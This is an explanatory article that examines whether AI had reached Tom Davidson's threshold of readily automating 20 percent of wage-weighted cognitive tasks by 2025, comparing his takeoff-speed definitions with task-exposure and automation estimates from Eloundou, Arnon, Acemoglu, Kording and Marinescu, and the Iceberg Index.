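# Whether AI had reached 20 percent automation of cognitive tasks by 2025

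## What "20 percent of cognitive tasks" means

In forecasting about artificial intelligence, "takeoff speed" is the time between AI that is useful but limited and AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a senior research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), modeled it as the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. The model weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. Davidson's central guess for the interval was about three years, so if AI had reached 20 percent by the end of 2025, that guess would put 100 percent at around the end of 2028 or earlier. The model is still in use as one of the benchmarks for the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative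 AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic.

### Why the clock starts at 20 percent

Davidson wanted a starting point at which AI matters across the economy but has not yet transformed it. He argued that 5 percent would be too low, because a few isolated successes such as automated driving could reach it, and that 50 percent would be too high, because AI might already have close to transformative effects by then. He called the choice of 20 "fairly arbitrary" and knew of no very principled way to fix either end of the interval. His model does not tie any visible event to 20 percent. Investors in the model "wake up" to AI's economic potential, and start spending much faster, at 6 percent.

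He also considered using economic growth, for instance the number of years between GDP growth of 5 percent and 30 percent a year. This would be easy to measure, but AI could improve explosively while regulation or a shortage of physical equipment kept GDP from growing much. Davidson adds in the longer *Takeoff speeds report* that economic signs may appear only long after AI has acquired dangerous capabilities.

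He therefore chose to measure capability, even though his quantities are mostly "not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today". He also saw some risk that they were "made-up concepts derived from a growth model". He argues that the percentage could be measured in principle by listing the cognitive tasks each person performs in a year, with the pay for each, and judging whether AI could do each task with a limited amount of engineering. This would require many arbitrary decisions about what to include, but could still produce rough conclusions. His defence seems right for rough conclusions. It would support a claim that the figure was far below 5 percent, or well above 50, much better than a claim that it was 22 percent rather than 18.

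### Cognitive tasks, and "readily" performing them

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely, or that "is done by the human brain". The second half of the definition makes it much wider than office work. In his example, a plumber performs cognitive tasks when taking in the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan to solve it and deciding from second to second what to do next, even though the plumber has to be in the room. Only the physical execution is excluded.

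This matters for any estimate based on desk jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that desk work accounted for half of all pay for cognitive tasks. An AI that could do 30 percent of desk work and nothing else would then score 15 percent on Davidson's scale.

Davidson also defines tasks at the lowest level, so that he doesn't have to give partial credit to an AI that can do part of a task. Proofreading a document, checking a mathematical proof and giving medical advice are broad examples, each with subtasks that may have subtasks of their own. If AI drafts a report and a person checks it, the drafting may count as automated, but the checking does not.

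The word "readily" carries two conditions:

- It would be profitable to do the engineering and change the workflow so that AI could perform the task in practice.
- Organisations could make those changes within one year if they treated them as a priority.

A task does not count if AI could do it only after people had put a lot of work into restructuring the process and preparing suitable inputs. The one-year limit applies to how long a firm would need if it tried. A firm that could adopt AI within a year therefore does not lower the percentage, even if it has no interest in AI and would actually take ten years.

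Davidson's definition excludes the cost of running the AI. When he wrote, he estimated that renting enough chips to match the computation of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and he expected AI to be cheaper than people at any task it could do. But an AI may be very expensive to run when it can first do a valuable task, and in that case he thinks it is more meaningful to track when automating the task becomes profitable.

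Another difficulty is that automating one task often standardises the work around it, which makes the next task easier to automate. Davidson accepts this objection and acknowledges that his model ignores the effect. Because of this effect, the percentage could rise for a while without any improvement in AI, just because firms had reorganised.

### Capability, capacity and use

Davidson says AI "could fully automate" a set of tasks only if it can perform them and there is enough computing power to run AIs in place of all the people who do them. In his example, an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks could fully automate almost none of them if there were only enough chips to run one copy.

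Three quantities are easy to confuse here, and Davidson has no short names for them, so this section uses its own labels. The *capability share* is the percentage of cognitive tasks, weighted by pay, that AI could readily perform. The *automatable share* includes only those tasks for which there is also enough computing power to replace everyone who does them. The *realised share* is the percentage that AI actually does in place of people.

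Email shows how they can differ. Davidson supposes that people worldwide write a billion emails a day. To replace them, AIs would have to be able to write more than a billion similarly useful emails a day. The table extends his example to four imagined situations.

| Situation | Capability share | Automatable share | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could write usable emails only after firms had spent three years rebuilding their records | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
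| A few months of profitable set-up would be enough, but the world's chips can handle only a tenth of all email | Counts | Does not count | At most a tenth counts |
| There are enough chips for all email, but most firms still have staff write it | Counts | Counts | Only the part that AI writes counts |
| AI writes all email and staff spend their time on other things | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The 20 percent threshold refers to the automatable share of tasks. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter post on the draft report, Davidson uses "20%-AI" to mean AI that could readily automate 20 percent of tasks, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. He expected use to trail well behind capability because new technologies usually take decades to show up in GDP, workers and organisations facing replacement would resist, and people would be cautious about handing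 decisions to machines.

In practice he treats the capability share and the automatable share as nearly the same. Training an advanced AI takes so much computation that anyone with enough chips to do it can usually run a very large number of copies afterwards, and in his simulations a shortage of chips rarely held automation back. He warns that this fails if powerful AI needs little training computation, since the stock of chips would then be smaller when the capability arrived. The warning applies to early dates for 20 percent, so anyone who argues for one from capability also has to ask whether there were enough chips to run the AI.

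### How retellings change the claim

Davidson's definition is long, and most people have seen it in a shorter form. A June 2023 summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten takes as its starting point AIs that can do "20% of all human jobs", by economic value. But jobs are bundles of tasks. If AI could do a fifth of the tasks in every occupation, but no occupation from end to end, Davidson's capability share would be 20 percent and the share of jobs would be zero. Davidson cites 2018 work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggesting that the real pattern is close to this, since most occupations contain some tasks suited to machine learning and few are suited to it throughout.

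The same summary defines "can automate" as "is theoretically smart enough to automate". That removes the one-year limit and the profit test, so an AI that would take a decade of reorganisation to become useful would still qualify. Together, the two changes make the threshold stricter than Davidson's in one respect and looser in another, and a reader cannot tell which effect is larger.

When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed Davidson for its podcast in May 2023, its staff member Rob Wiblin introduced the subject as AI "being able to do 20% of the work humans are doing". Without the word "cognitive", the total includes lifting, carrying and assembling, so the same AI scores lower. Davidson's own wording was not always precise either. In an extract from the interview, *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, he speaks first of "20% of cognitive tasks in the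 broader economy" and a moment later of a "20% economic impact threshold", although AI has an economic impact only if people use it.

Sources also differ on the base year. A description of Rational Animations' *When will AI automate all mental work, and how fast?* (2025), a video about the model, refers to "all current cognitive labor". Davidson weights tasks as of 2020 because people move towards tasks that machines cannot do, so a measure based on current work would tend to understate how much of the original work AI had taken over. His own texts differ slightly on the year. The post mentions economic value in 2022, while the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the interactive version, weights tasks by their share of output in 2020. These differences are small compared with the difference between jobs and tasks.

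### Effective compute and the FLOP gap

Davidson links the percentage of tasks to the amount of computation used to train an AI. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip, so a training run of 3e24 FLOP uses 3 trillion trillion operations.

Raw computation is a poor guide to capability over several years, because researchers keep finding algorithms that achieve more with each operation. Davidson therefore multiplies the physical computation by a factor for the quality of the software, and calls the product effective compute. He expresses it in 2020-FLOP: the number of operations that someone using the algorithms of 2020 would have needed to train an equally capable system. If the software of 2025 made each operation worth ten of those from 2020 (his illustration, not a measurement), then a run of 1e26 FLOP in 2025 would amount to 1e27 2020-FLOP. For the largest training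 run at any date, the formula is

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

The *effective FLOP gap* is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can readily perform 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and he considers anything from one to eight orders plausible. In his best-guess scenario, AI reaches 20 percent at 1e32 2020-FLOP and 100 percent at 1e36. The length of takeoff is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, for example, a four-order gap would take eight years to cross.

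The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had a training run about 300 times larger than that of its predecessor, GPT-2. After using both, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests it is about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and animals suggest about two orders of magnitude. Davidson ranks the gap second among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain, after the total requirement for full automation.

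### Davidson's own placement

In Davidson's opinion, AI systems were "not close to being able to readily perform 20% of all cognitive tasks" when the largest training run was about 3e24 FLOP, a figure he dates to July 2022 and attributes to Google's language model PaLM. He inferred from the AI industry's small revenues that these systems could not readily automate even 1 percent.

He also thought that another 300-fold increase in effective compute, to about 1e27 2020-FLOP, would not be enough for 20 percent, and he would probably have put the threshold above 1e28. He would have put it lower only if he assumed that full automation needed unusually little compute, around 1e30. He based these figures on reading papers about how performance grows with scale, trying out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and extrapolating rough estimates of AI's economic value, rather than on going through a list of tasks.

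The June 2023 summary on Astral Codex Ten points out that AI companies may capture only a fraction of the value they create, especially when they give products away, so low revenue need not mean low capability. Its author was no longer sure that AI was below 20 percent, and said this had probably been truer in January, when the draft came out. However, he was thinking of jobs that AI was clever enough to do, which is a different test from Davidson's.

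Readers who asked for a public tracker of the percentage found none. The nearest substitute was a curve in the interactive model that the research group Epoch had programmed. With the default settings, it showed a negligible share at the time and reached 1 percent only around 2029. The curve cannot settle where AI stood in 2025, because its values follow from compute requirements that Davidson chose, and nobody updates them by testing AI on tasks. Davidson also ran the model thousands of times with randomly drawn assumptions, but he had it redraw any set which implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy. Those simulations therefore don't independently support his low estimate of AI's current share.

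## How a wage-weighted task share is calculated

Davidson gives the exact formula for weighting tasks by pay in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*:

weight of task T = Σᵢ (hours person i spends on T × hourly pay of i) ÷ Σᵢ (total earnings of i)

A task's weight depends on the wages paid for the time all workers spend on it. An hour of a surgeon's time therefore counts for more than an hour of a receptionist's, but a task that takes millions of people ten minutes a day can outweigh one that occupies a few specialists full time. The capability share is the sum of the weights of all the tasks that AI could readily perform.

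### The missing hours

The calculation needs a list of the tasks in each occupation, the time workers spend on each task, their pay, and the number of workers. For the United States, all of this data exists except the time spent on each task. O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists the tasks, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and average pay by occupation. O*NET also has ratings of how important each task is to the job and how often workers do it, but it does not record how many hours the task takes.

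Unless researchers ask workers how they spend their week, they need a substitute for the time spent on each task. For example, in *Augmented Human Capital*, a recent working paper on wages in Colombia, Espinal Maya (2026) had a language model rate 18,796 O*NET task statements for how much AI could help a person with them, then averaged the ratings within each occupation, weighting them by O*NET's importance scores. Importance is a poor substitute for time. Calling an ambulance may be one of the most important things a receptionist ever does, but it takes two minutes. Frequency is not much better, since a task done several times a day may take a minute or an hour each time.

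The pay data are also less detailed than the formula requires. Davidson multiplies each person's hours by that person's pay, but the published figure is an average for the whole occupation. If junior lawyers do most of the drafting and senior lawyers do most of the negotiating, using lawyers' average pay gives drafting too much weight. Where AI is best at junior work, this error overstates AI's share.

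### An economy of three occupations

The invented economy below has 100 workers, who each work 40 hours a week. AI can readily perform two of their twelve tasks.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly pay | AI could readily perform | Other mental tasks | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 40 | $20 | Entering invoices (18 hours) | Chasing late payments (10), answering queries (8), settling disputes (4) | None |
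| Lawyers | 20 | $80 | First drafts of contracts (7 hours) | Advising clients (15), negotiating (10), reviewing contracts (8) | None |
| Plumbers | 40 | $30 | None | Finding the fault (6), dealing with customers (6), planning the repair (4) | Making the repair (24) |

Together, the clerks spend 720 hours a week entering invoices and earn $14,400 for it. The lawyers spend 140 hours on first drafts and earn $11,200. All 100 workers earn $144,000, so entering invoices has a weight of 10 percent and drafting contracts has a weight of 7.8 percent, even though the clerks put in about five times as many hours. The sum is about 18 percent. Counting tasks or hours instead, or leaving out physical work, gives other answers:

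| Measure | Share of all labour | Share of cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 2 of 12 (17%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Hours | 860 of 4,000 (22%) | 860 of 3,040 (28%) |
| Pay | $25,600 of $144,000 (18%) | $25,600 of $115,200 (22%) |

The AI is the same in all six cells. It scores higher when tasks are weighted by hours than by pay because most of the work it can do is low-paid. It scores lowest when all tasks are counted equally because entering invoices is an unusually long task.

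Davidson's scale weights tasks by pay, but it is less clear whether the share should be 18 or 22 percent. His formula divides by everything people earn, which gives 18 percent. But an AI that could do every cognitive task in this economy would then score only 80 percent, because the total includes the plumbers' pay for making repairs. For the scale to reach 100 percent when AI can do all cognitive tasks, the total has to exclude pay for physical work, which gives 22 percent.

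Even then, the result depends on how much of the repair is physical. Plumbers keep making decisions while they work, and Davidson counts those decisions as cognitive. If half their pay for the 24 hours were for thinking, total cognitive pay would rise to $129,600 and AI's share would fall to 19.8 percent. The formula doesn't specify how to divide the pay for an hour in which someone thinks and moves at the same time.

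Davidson skips this problem when he converts percentages into dollars. He takes world GDP to be about $100 trillion, assumes that half of it goes to workers, and concludes that automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. He calls this "a bit aggressive", since many tasks are partly physical.

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings working paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025), tabulated US employment and pay by occupation for 2023. Manual and service occupations had 44 percent of the jobs but only 30 percent of the pay. Under Davidson's definition, the threshold therefore falls between about a seventh of all US pay, which would exclude these occupations entirely, and a fifth, which would count every paid hour as cognitive.

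Replacing hours with importance ratings can have a larger effect than any of this. Entering invoices takes up 45 percent of a clerk's week. Suppose O*NET's raters gave it an importance of 2 and gave each of the clerk's other three tasks a 4. Invoice entry would then account for 2/14, or 14 percent, of the clerks' pay, and AI's share of cognitive pay in the whole economy would drop from 22 to 14 percent.

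### Broad tasks and partial automation

The table treats drafting a contract as one task, which AI either can or cannot do. Suppose five of the seven hours are spent assembling standard clauses and filling in the details, which AI could readily do, and two are spent on unusual terms, which it could not. A strict rater would say AI cannot draft contracts, and AI's share of cognitive pay would be 12.5 percent. A generous rater would count the whole task as something AI can do and get 22 percent. Davidson's rule of splitting work into its lowest-level subtasks gives 19 percent.

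His rule is the most accurate of the three, but the available data are not detailed enough to apply it fully. O*NET has around twenty task statements for a typical occupation, and many of them cover several activities. Anyone applying the rule has to round partly automated tasks up or down, or give them partial credit, which requires guessing how a task's hours divide among its parts.

Partial automation also creates work. If AI assembles the standard clauses, which used to take a lawyer five hours, the lawyer may need two hours to check them. Davidson's scale gives this checking no weight unless lawyers were already doing it in 2020. He would count five hours as work that AI could do, although the lawyer saves only three. A capability share can therefore be well above the share of time the same AI saves.

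### Which country and which year

Davidson's dollar figures cover the whole world, but the best data on tasks are American. To apply the American data to Colombia, Espinal Maya had to link US occupations to 440 Colombian ones through an international classification, which produced 66,157 links. This assumes that people with matching job titles do similar work. About half of the 105,517 workers in the sample had informal jobs, and a bookkeeper in an informal shop probably doesn't divide the week the way an American accounts clerk does.

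Weighting by pay reduces the influence of poorer countries but doesn't remove it. One American who earns $50 an hour counts as much as ten people who earn $5 an hour. If AI could readily perform 24 percent of cognitive work in rich countries and 12 percent elsewhere, and rich countries accounted for 60 percent of cognitive pay, the world figure would be 19 percent. The share is probably higher in rich countries, because AI counts as "readily" able to do a task only if using it is profitable. A change to a firm's workflow that pays for itself at American wages may not do so where labour costs a tenth as much.

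Using 2020 as the base year removes the effect of earlier software. If spreadsheets and booking websites had fully taken over a task by 2020, nobody was paid to do it that year, so its weight is zero. Davidson similarly wanted the AI that people already used at work by 2020 to be part of the starting point. He therefore defines how much AI adds to cognitive output by comparing actual output with what people would produce without any AI developed after 2020.

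If the weights used current pay rather than 2020 pay, the measured share in the invented economy would fall to zero once AI had taken over invoices and first drafts and the clerks and lawyers had moved to other tasks. Fixed weights avoid this, but they give no weight to tasks that have appeared since 2020, so they describe less and less of what people do. After five years this is probably a small problem for most occupations.

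The automatable share also depends on how much work AI could produce. Davidson points out that if AI took over email and people spent the extra time writing code, AI would have to produce more code than before to replace them all. Coding would keep its 2020 weight, but automating it would take more computing power.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, the automated share falls when the economy creates new mental tasks for people, because people then do a larger part of the total. With a fixed list of tasks from 2020, the share could fall only if AI got worse.

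### Kording and Marinescu's figure of 14 percent

The same paper contains an estimate that readers could easily mistake for an answer to Davidson's question. Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, which consists of work that people could do virtually, and simulate what happens to wages as machines take over intelligence tasks. Under their main assumptions, wages first rise and then fall, so the effect of further automation depends on how much has already happened. They suggest that the automated share was around 14 percent in 2018 and "somewhat higher" in 2025.

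Kording and Marinescu estimate the share of tasks that machines have automated from the types of jobs people hold. Routine jobs made up 49 percent of all cognitive jobs in the United States between 1976 and 1989, and about 35 percent by 2018. They assume "for the sake of argument" that information and communication technology caused the whole decline, so they put the automated share at 14 percent.

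Both percentages come from a 2020 article in *Labour Economics*. *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of that article, allows a rough check of the first. It uses a monthly US household survey and counts sales and office jobs as routine cognitive work, and management and professional jobs as non-routine cognitive work. In 1976–1989, 16.6 percent of people aged 16 to 75 had a routine cognitive job and 18.1 percent had a non-routine one. Routine jobs therefore made up 48 percent of cognitive jobs, close to the 49 percent that Kording and Marinescu cite.

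The subtraction is correct, but it doesn't show how many jobs machines replaced. If 49 of 100 cognitive jobs are routine, the routine share can fall to 35 percent in at least three ways: 14 routine jobs become non-routine, about 22 routine jobs disappear while the 51 non-routine jobs stay as they are, or no routine job disappears and the number of non-routine jobs grows from 51 to 91. The same decline could therefore occur whether machines replaced about 22 percent of the original jobs or none of them.

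For much of the period, the data look most like the case in which no routine jobs disappear. Cortes and colleagues found that an average of 17.1 percent of people had routine cognitive jobs in 1990–2012, slightly more than before, while the figure for non-routine cognitive jobs had grown to 22.7 percent. The routine share had fallen by about five points even though routine employment had not fallen. Within those years, however, routine cognitive employment did fall, from a peak of 18.2 percent of people in the 1990s to 14.8 percent at the end of 2012.

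Automation may not explain all of that fall either. About two-thirds of it came after early 2007, during the Great Recession and the weak recovery. But the slump cannot fully explain the fall, because job prospects worsened more for routine cognitive workers than for non-routine ones. Between the expansion of the 1980s and 2009–2012, the monthly chance that an unemployed routine cognitive worker would find another routine cognitive job halved from 15.8 to 7.9 percent, while the equivalent figure for non-routine cognitive workers fell only from 14.8 to 11.7 percent. This suggests a cause specific to routine work, which could include offshoring as well as software.

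The figure is also based on jobs, whereas Davidson's measure is based on pay. In Kording and Marinescu's pay data for 2023, routine cognitive jobs paid about half as much as non-routine ones. If that had been true throughout the period, the routine share of cognitive pay would have fallen from 32 to 21 percent, a decline of 11 points instead of 14. Kording and Marinescu at one point describe their result as 14 percent "of all jobs", but their percentages refer to cognitive jobs, which were 56 percent of US employment in 2023, so the equivalent for all jobs is about 8 percent.

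Cognitive jobs also do not match either paper's definition of the tasks. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that some cognitive jobs, such as surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court, belong in their physical sector because people have to do them in person. Davidson would count the thinking in all of these and in manual jobs, so his list of tasks is broader than theirs.

The largest difference is the baseline. The decline that Kording and Marinescu measured ends in 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it excludes any effect of recent language models. They give no calculation for the "somewhat higher" figure in 2025. In their 2023 data, the routine share of cognitive jobs is 37 percent, slightly above the 2018 figure, although the two numbers come from different surveys.

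Almost none of the 14 percent would count on Davidson's scale, because software had automated that work before 2020. Adding it to later progress in AI would make the threshold much too easy to reach. AI would then need to automate only another 6 of the remaining 86 percentage points to reach 20 percent. That is 7 percent of the tasks people still did in 2020, about a third of what Davidson's threshold requires.

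## What task-exposure studies measure

Kording and Marinescu's estimate ends before ChatGPT, whereas exposure studies start with the kind of language model behind it. For each work task on a list, raters judge whether AI could substantially cut the time it takes. The share of tasks they count as exposed can exceed 50 percent. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" mistakenly picture 80 percent of it disappearing.

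*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and many of the ratings that later studies reuse. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at the University of Pennsylvania. The International Monetary Fund and the OECD have cited its figures, according to Cohere (2026), an AI company.

### How Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks

The study covers 1,016 US occupations and 19,265 tasks from O*NET. O*NET links tasks to 2,087 broader "detailed work activities". For example, the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to a casino cashier who cashes checks and to an online merchant who emails order confirmations.

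People rated all the activities and some of the tasks. The authors rated the activities that clearly required physical work, and contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models rated the rest. Separately, an early version of GPT-4 rated every task. The authors adjusted its instructions slightly so that its ratings would agree better with a set of human ones.

The raters had to imagine a worker with average expertise, a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. They had to assume that the model could take in about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year unless the worker supplied it. They then put each task in one of three classes:

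- *Not exposed:* the language model would not halve the time the task takes, or would make the result worse.
- *Directly exposed:* a chat interface such as ChatGPT would cut the time by at least half at equal quality.
- *Exposed with extra software:* the chat interface would not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on the language model that would halve the time. The authors also put tasks here if they needed an AI that could read or create images.

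Quality counts as equal if the recipient would not notice or care that AI had helped with the work. The authors call the 50 percent threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because it would be easy for raters to interpret. They guessed that real time savings would be slightly or significantly smaller than the ratings suggested.

The headline share depends on how much weight the tasks in the third class get. Eloundou and colleagues counted them in three ways:

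| Count | Weight for tasks that need extra software | Share of tasks, human raters | Share of tasks, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (α) | None | 15% | 14% |
| Middle (β) | Half | 31% | 35% |
| Broad (ζ) | Full | 47% | 56% |

The best-known result from *GPTs are GPTs* uses the middle count. About 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. The abstract of the 2024 version, published in *Science*, compares the language model alone with the model plus software. The model alone could affect over half the tasks in 1.8 percent of jobs. Adding current and likely future software raises the figure to just over 46 percent, so almost all of the larger number depends on software, some of which did not yet exist.

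None of these shares is weighted by pay. Eloundou and colleagues weighted all tasks equally in some calculations and counted the tasks O*NET calls "core" twice in others. Weighting by pay would probably raise the shares, because better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. On the broad count, human raters put average exposure at 9 percent in jobs that need little preparation and 71 percent in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree.

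The human and GPT-4 columns have similar totals, but the two sets of ratings often disagree about individual tasks. They matched 81 percent of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but they would have matched about 75 percent of the time by chance, since each set had only about 15 percent of tasks in that class. The published agreement rate implies that only about 5 percent of tasks were rated directly exposed in both sets. That is about a third of the tasks in each narrow count, so the two counts consist mostly of different tasks. The broad counts overlap much more, with about 43 percent of all tasks in both.

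### Why an exposed task is not an automated task

If AI halves the time a task takes, a person still has to do the rest of the work. Eloundou and colleagues gave their raters the example of a doctor prescribing allergy medication, among others. The example was labeled as exposed with extra software, with a note that a person would still have to use judgment and make the final decision.

The imagined software did not have to be much like anything in use, as other examples show. The guidance counts negotiating contracts as exposed because each side could write out its position and have a language model settle the dispute. It adds that many people would have to agree to work this way. A firm could not do this alone even if it made it a priority, so the task might well fail Davidson's one-year test. The guidance also counts booking restaurant tables as exposed, although it says that booking websites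 already do this and that it is unclear what a language model would add.

Raters also had only a short description of each task. The human raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to, so an activity shared by a casino cashier and an online merchant could get the same rating for both. The *Science* version acknowledges that the raters lacked diverse occupational experience, which limited their understanding of the tasks, the workflows and the software people use. Autor and Thompson (2024) reproduce this passage in slides on how economists equate exposure with job loss.

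However, when Eloundou and colleagues applied the labels themselves, their impression was that the halving test corresponded closely to whether AI could do the core of a task or nearly all of it, though they give no figures. If they are right, many exposed tasks leave a person with much less than half the work.

A simple conversion shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. It assumes that the US workforce does 100 hours of work, divided in the same proportions as the human ratings: 15 hours directly exposed, 32 hours exposed with extra software and 53 hours not exposed. It also assumes that AI saves half the time on exposed work and nothing on the rest. The last column uses the lower of the two totals from the previous section, in which about 70 percent of pay is for cognitive work, and assumes that all the hours saved are cognitive.

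| How much of the extra software exists | Time saved, as a share of all work | Time saved, as a share of cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 11% |
| Enough for half the tasks that need it | 15.5% | 22% |
| All | 23.5% | 34% |

The same ratings can therefore put AI at about half of Davidson's threshold or well beyond it, depending mainly on whether anyone has built the software.

Even these figures are more precise than the ratings allow. A task counts as exposed whether AI saves 50 or 95 percent of the time it takes, but not if AI saves 45 percent. With all the extra software in place, the ratings are therefore consistent with a saving of 23.5 hours, but also with one of more than 70, if AI did exposed tasks completely and nearly halved the time for everything else. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* makes the related criticism that many forecasting methods do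 not separate full from partial automation.

### The automation scale and the figure of 40 percent

Eloundou and colleagues also rated tasks on a separate automation scale that does make this distinction. It sorts tasks by how much of each one AI could complete at high quality: none, less than 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used this scale in September 2025 to forecast AI's effect on productivity. In the group's paper, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon treated tasks in the lowest two categories as not exposed. He gave the others a value near the middle of their range, so a task counted as 70 percent exposed if AI could do 50 to 90 percent of it. He then averaged these values across the tasks in each occupation and weighted the occupations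 by their total pay in 2021–2024.

By this measure, 40 percent of US labour income was exposed. The most exposed group was office and administrative support, at 75.5 percent, followed by business and financial operations at 68.4 percent and computer and mathematical occupations at 62.6 percent. Exposure was 49.9 percent in management, 23.1 percent among healthcare practitioners and 8.9 percent in construction. Exposure was highest in occupations around the 80th percentile of earnings, where AI could do about half the work on average.

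Arnon's 40 percent figure is similar in form to the wage-weighted task share that Davidson's definition calls for, and is twice Davidson's threshold. It gives partial credit for partly automatable tasks and weights occupations by pay, although it treats all tasks within an occupation as equally long. But Arnon's use of "automation" includes tools that help people work more efficiently, and he did not conclude that AI could replace 40 percent of labour. He assumed that firms would eventually automate only 23 percent of the exposed tasks, which reduced the share to just under 10 percent of GDP.

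In his breakdown, only about 1 percent of US employment was in the top category, where AI would need no significant human oversight. For more than a quarter of employment, AI could do between 90 and 99 percent of the work.

### Acemoglu's figure of under 5 percent

The 23 percent figure reached Arnon through the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, whose calculation is the usual source for low estimates. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, set out to estimate how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. He used the same automation scale and weighted occupations by their total pay in 2019–2022. He found that 20 percent of US labour tasks were exposed, which matches the number in Davidson's threshold only by coincidence. He then multiplied by the fraction of exposed tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within the decade:

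20% exposed × 23% profitable = 4.6% of all tasks.

Acemoglu and Arnon used the same ratings, but their exposure figures differ because they read the scale differently. For convenience, Eloundou and colleagues had given the five categories scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do 50 percent of a task, and left out tasks that scored 0.5 or lower. By the original definition, the 0.5 category contained tasks that AI could do 50 to 90 percent of.

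| How much of the task AI could do | Weight in Acemoglu's estimate | Weight in Arnon's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Less than 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 50–90% | 0% | 70% |
| 90–99% | 75% | 95% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Arnon's employment figures allow a rough check of this explanation. If 25 percent of work is in the 90–99 percent category and 1 percent is in the top category, Acemoglu's weights give 0.75 × 25 + 1, or about 20 percent. Fruits and Stout (2026) conclude in their research review, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, that such forecasts differ more in their assumptions than in their data. Here, an assumption about what a single category means accounts for most of the difference between 20 and 40 percent.

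The 4.6 percent is a ten-year forecast of the share of tasks that AI will affect, including those where people go on working with its help. It does not measure the share of work that AI had automated by 2025. Acemoglu assumed that AI would cut labour costs in these tasks by an average of 27 percent, or about 1.2 percent of all labour costs. After allowing for non-labour production costs, he estimated a productivity gain of no more than 0.66 percent over the ten years.

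Both of Acemoglu's main inputs are open to challenge. The 23 percent comes from a study of the cost of automating tasks with computer vision, and he extended it to every kind of exposed task. He says this is "not an innocuous step", but he had no equivalent estimate for other kinds of AI. The share of exposed tasks worth automating with language models could be higher, since one general-purpose model can serve many firms and tasks, or lower, if checking the output costs more than it saves.

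The 27 percent is the average of two results with early language models. People using ChatGPT-3.5 finished short professional writing tasks 40 percent faster, and an AI assistant made customer service workers 14 percent faster. Acemoglu left out a trial in which programmers using an early version of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, were 55.8 percent faster, because he thought the task was too well suited to the tool to be typical. Including it would have raised the average to 36 percent.

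Better models probably save more than this, though Acemoglu argues that his figures may already be too high for tasks where success depends on context and is hard to measure. The dispute about savings matters less than the one about profitability for estimating how many tasks AI can do, because doubling the savings would double his productivity forecast but leave the 4.6 percent unchanged.

### Ratings from late 2025

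Two studies from October 2025 rate something other than the time a task takes. The first, *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), a project led from MIT, avoids the problem of imagined software by starting from existing products. It collected more than 13,000 AI tools from software directories and from Zapier, a platform for automating office work. A language model judged which human skills each tool could perform, and people reviewed the results. The study counts a skill as automatable if a language model can use existing tools to perform relevant tasks.

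For each occupation, the index combines the skills it requires, how important they are and whether AI can perform them. Chopra and colleagues then weighted the occupations by employment and wages. They found that the skills AI could perform in technology occupations were worth 2.2 percent of all US wages, or about $211 billion. For administrative, financial and professional work, the figure was 11.7 percent, or about $1.2 trillion. They also say that AI could technically perform about 16 percent of classified labour tasks, which is a share of tasks rather than wages.

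These estimates could be too high or too low. The index assumes that if AI can use a skill in one occupation, it can use it in others, so a tool that analyses sales data for a shop would also count towards data analysis being automatable in a hospital. The authors acknowledge that this may overstate exposure. But the index leaves out abilities of the newest models that nobody had yet turned into a product, so the authors consider it conservative.

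The researchers tested the technology part of the index by comparing it with use of Anthropic's Claude models across US states. When they sorted the states into three groups by each measure, 69 percent of states fell into the same group on both. This suggests that the index ranks places reasonably well, but the comparison cannot show whether 2.2 or 11.7 percent is the right level.

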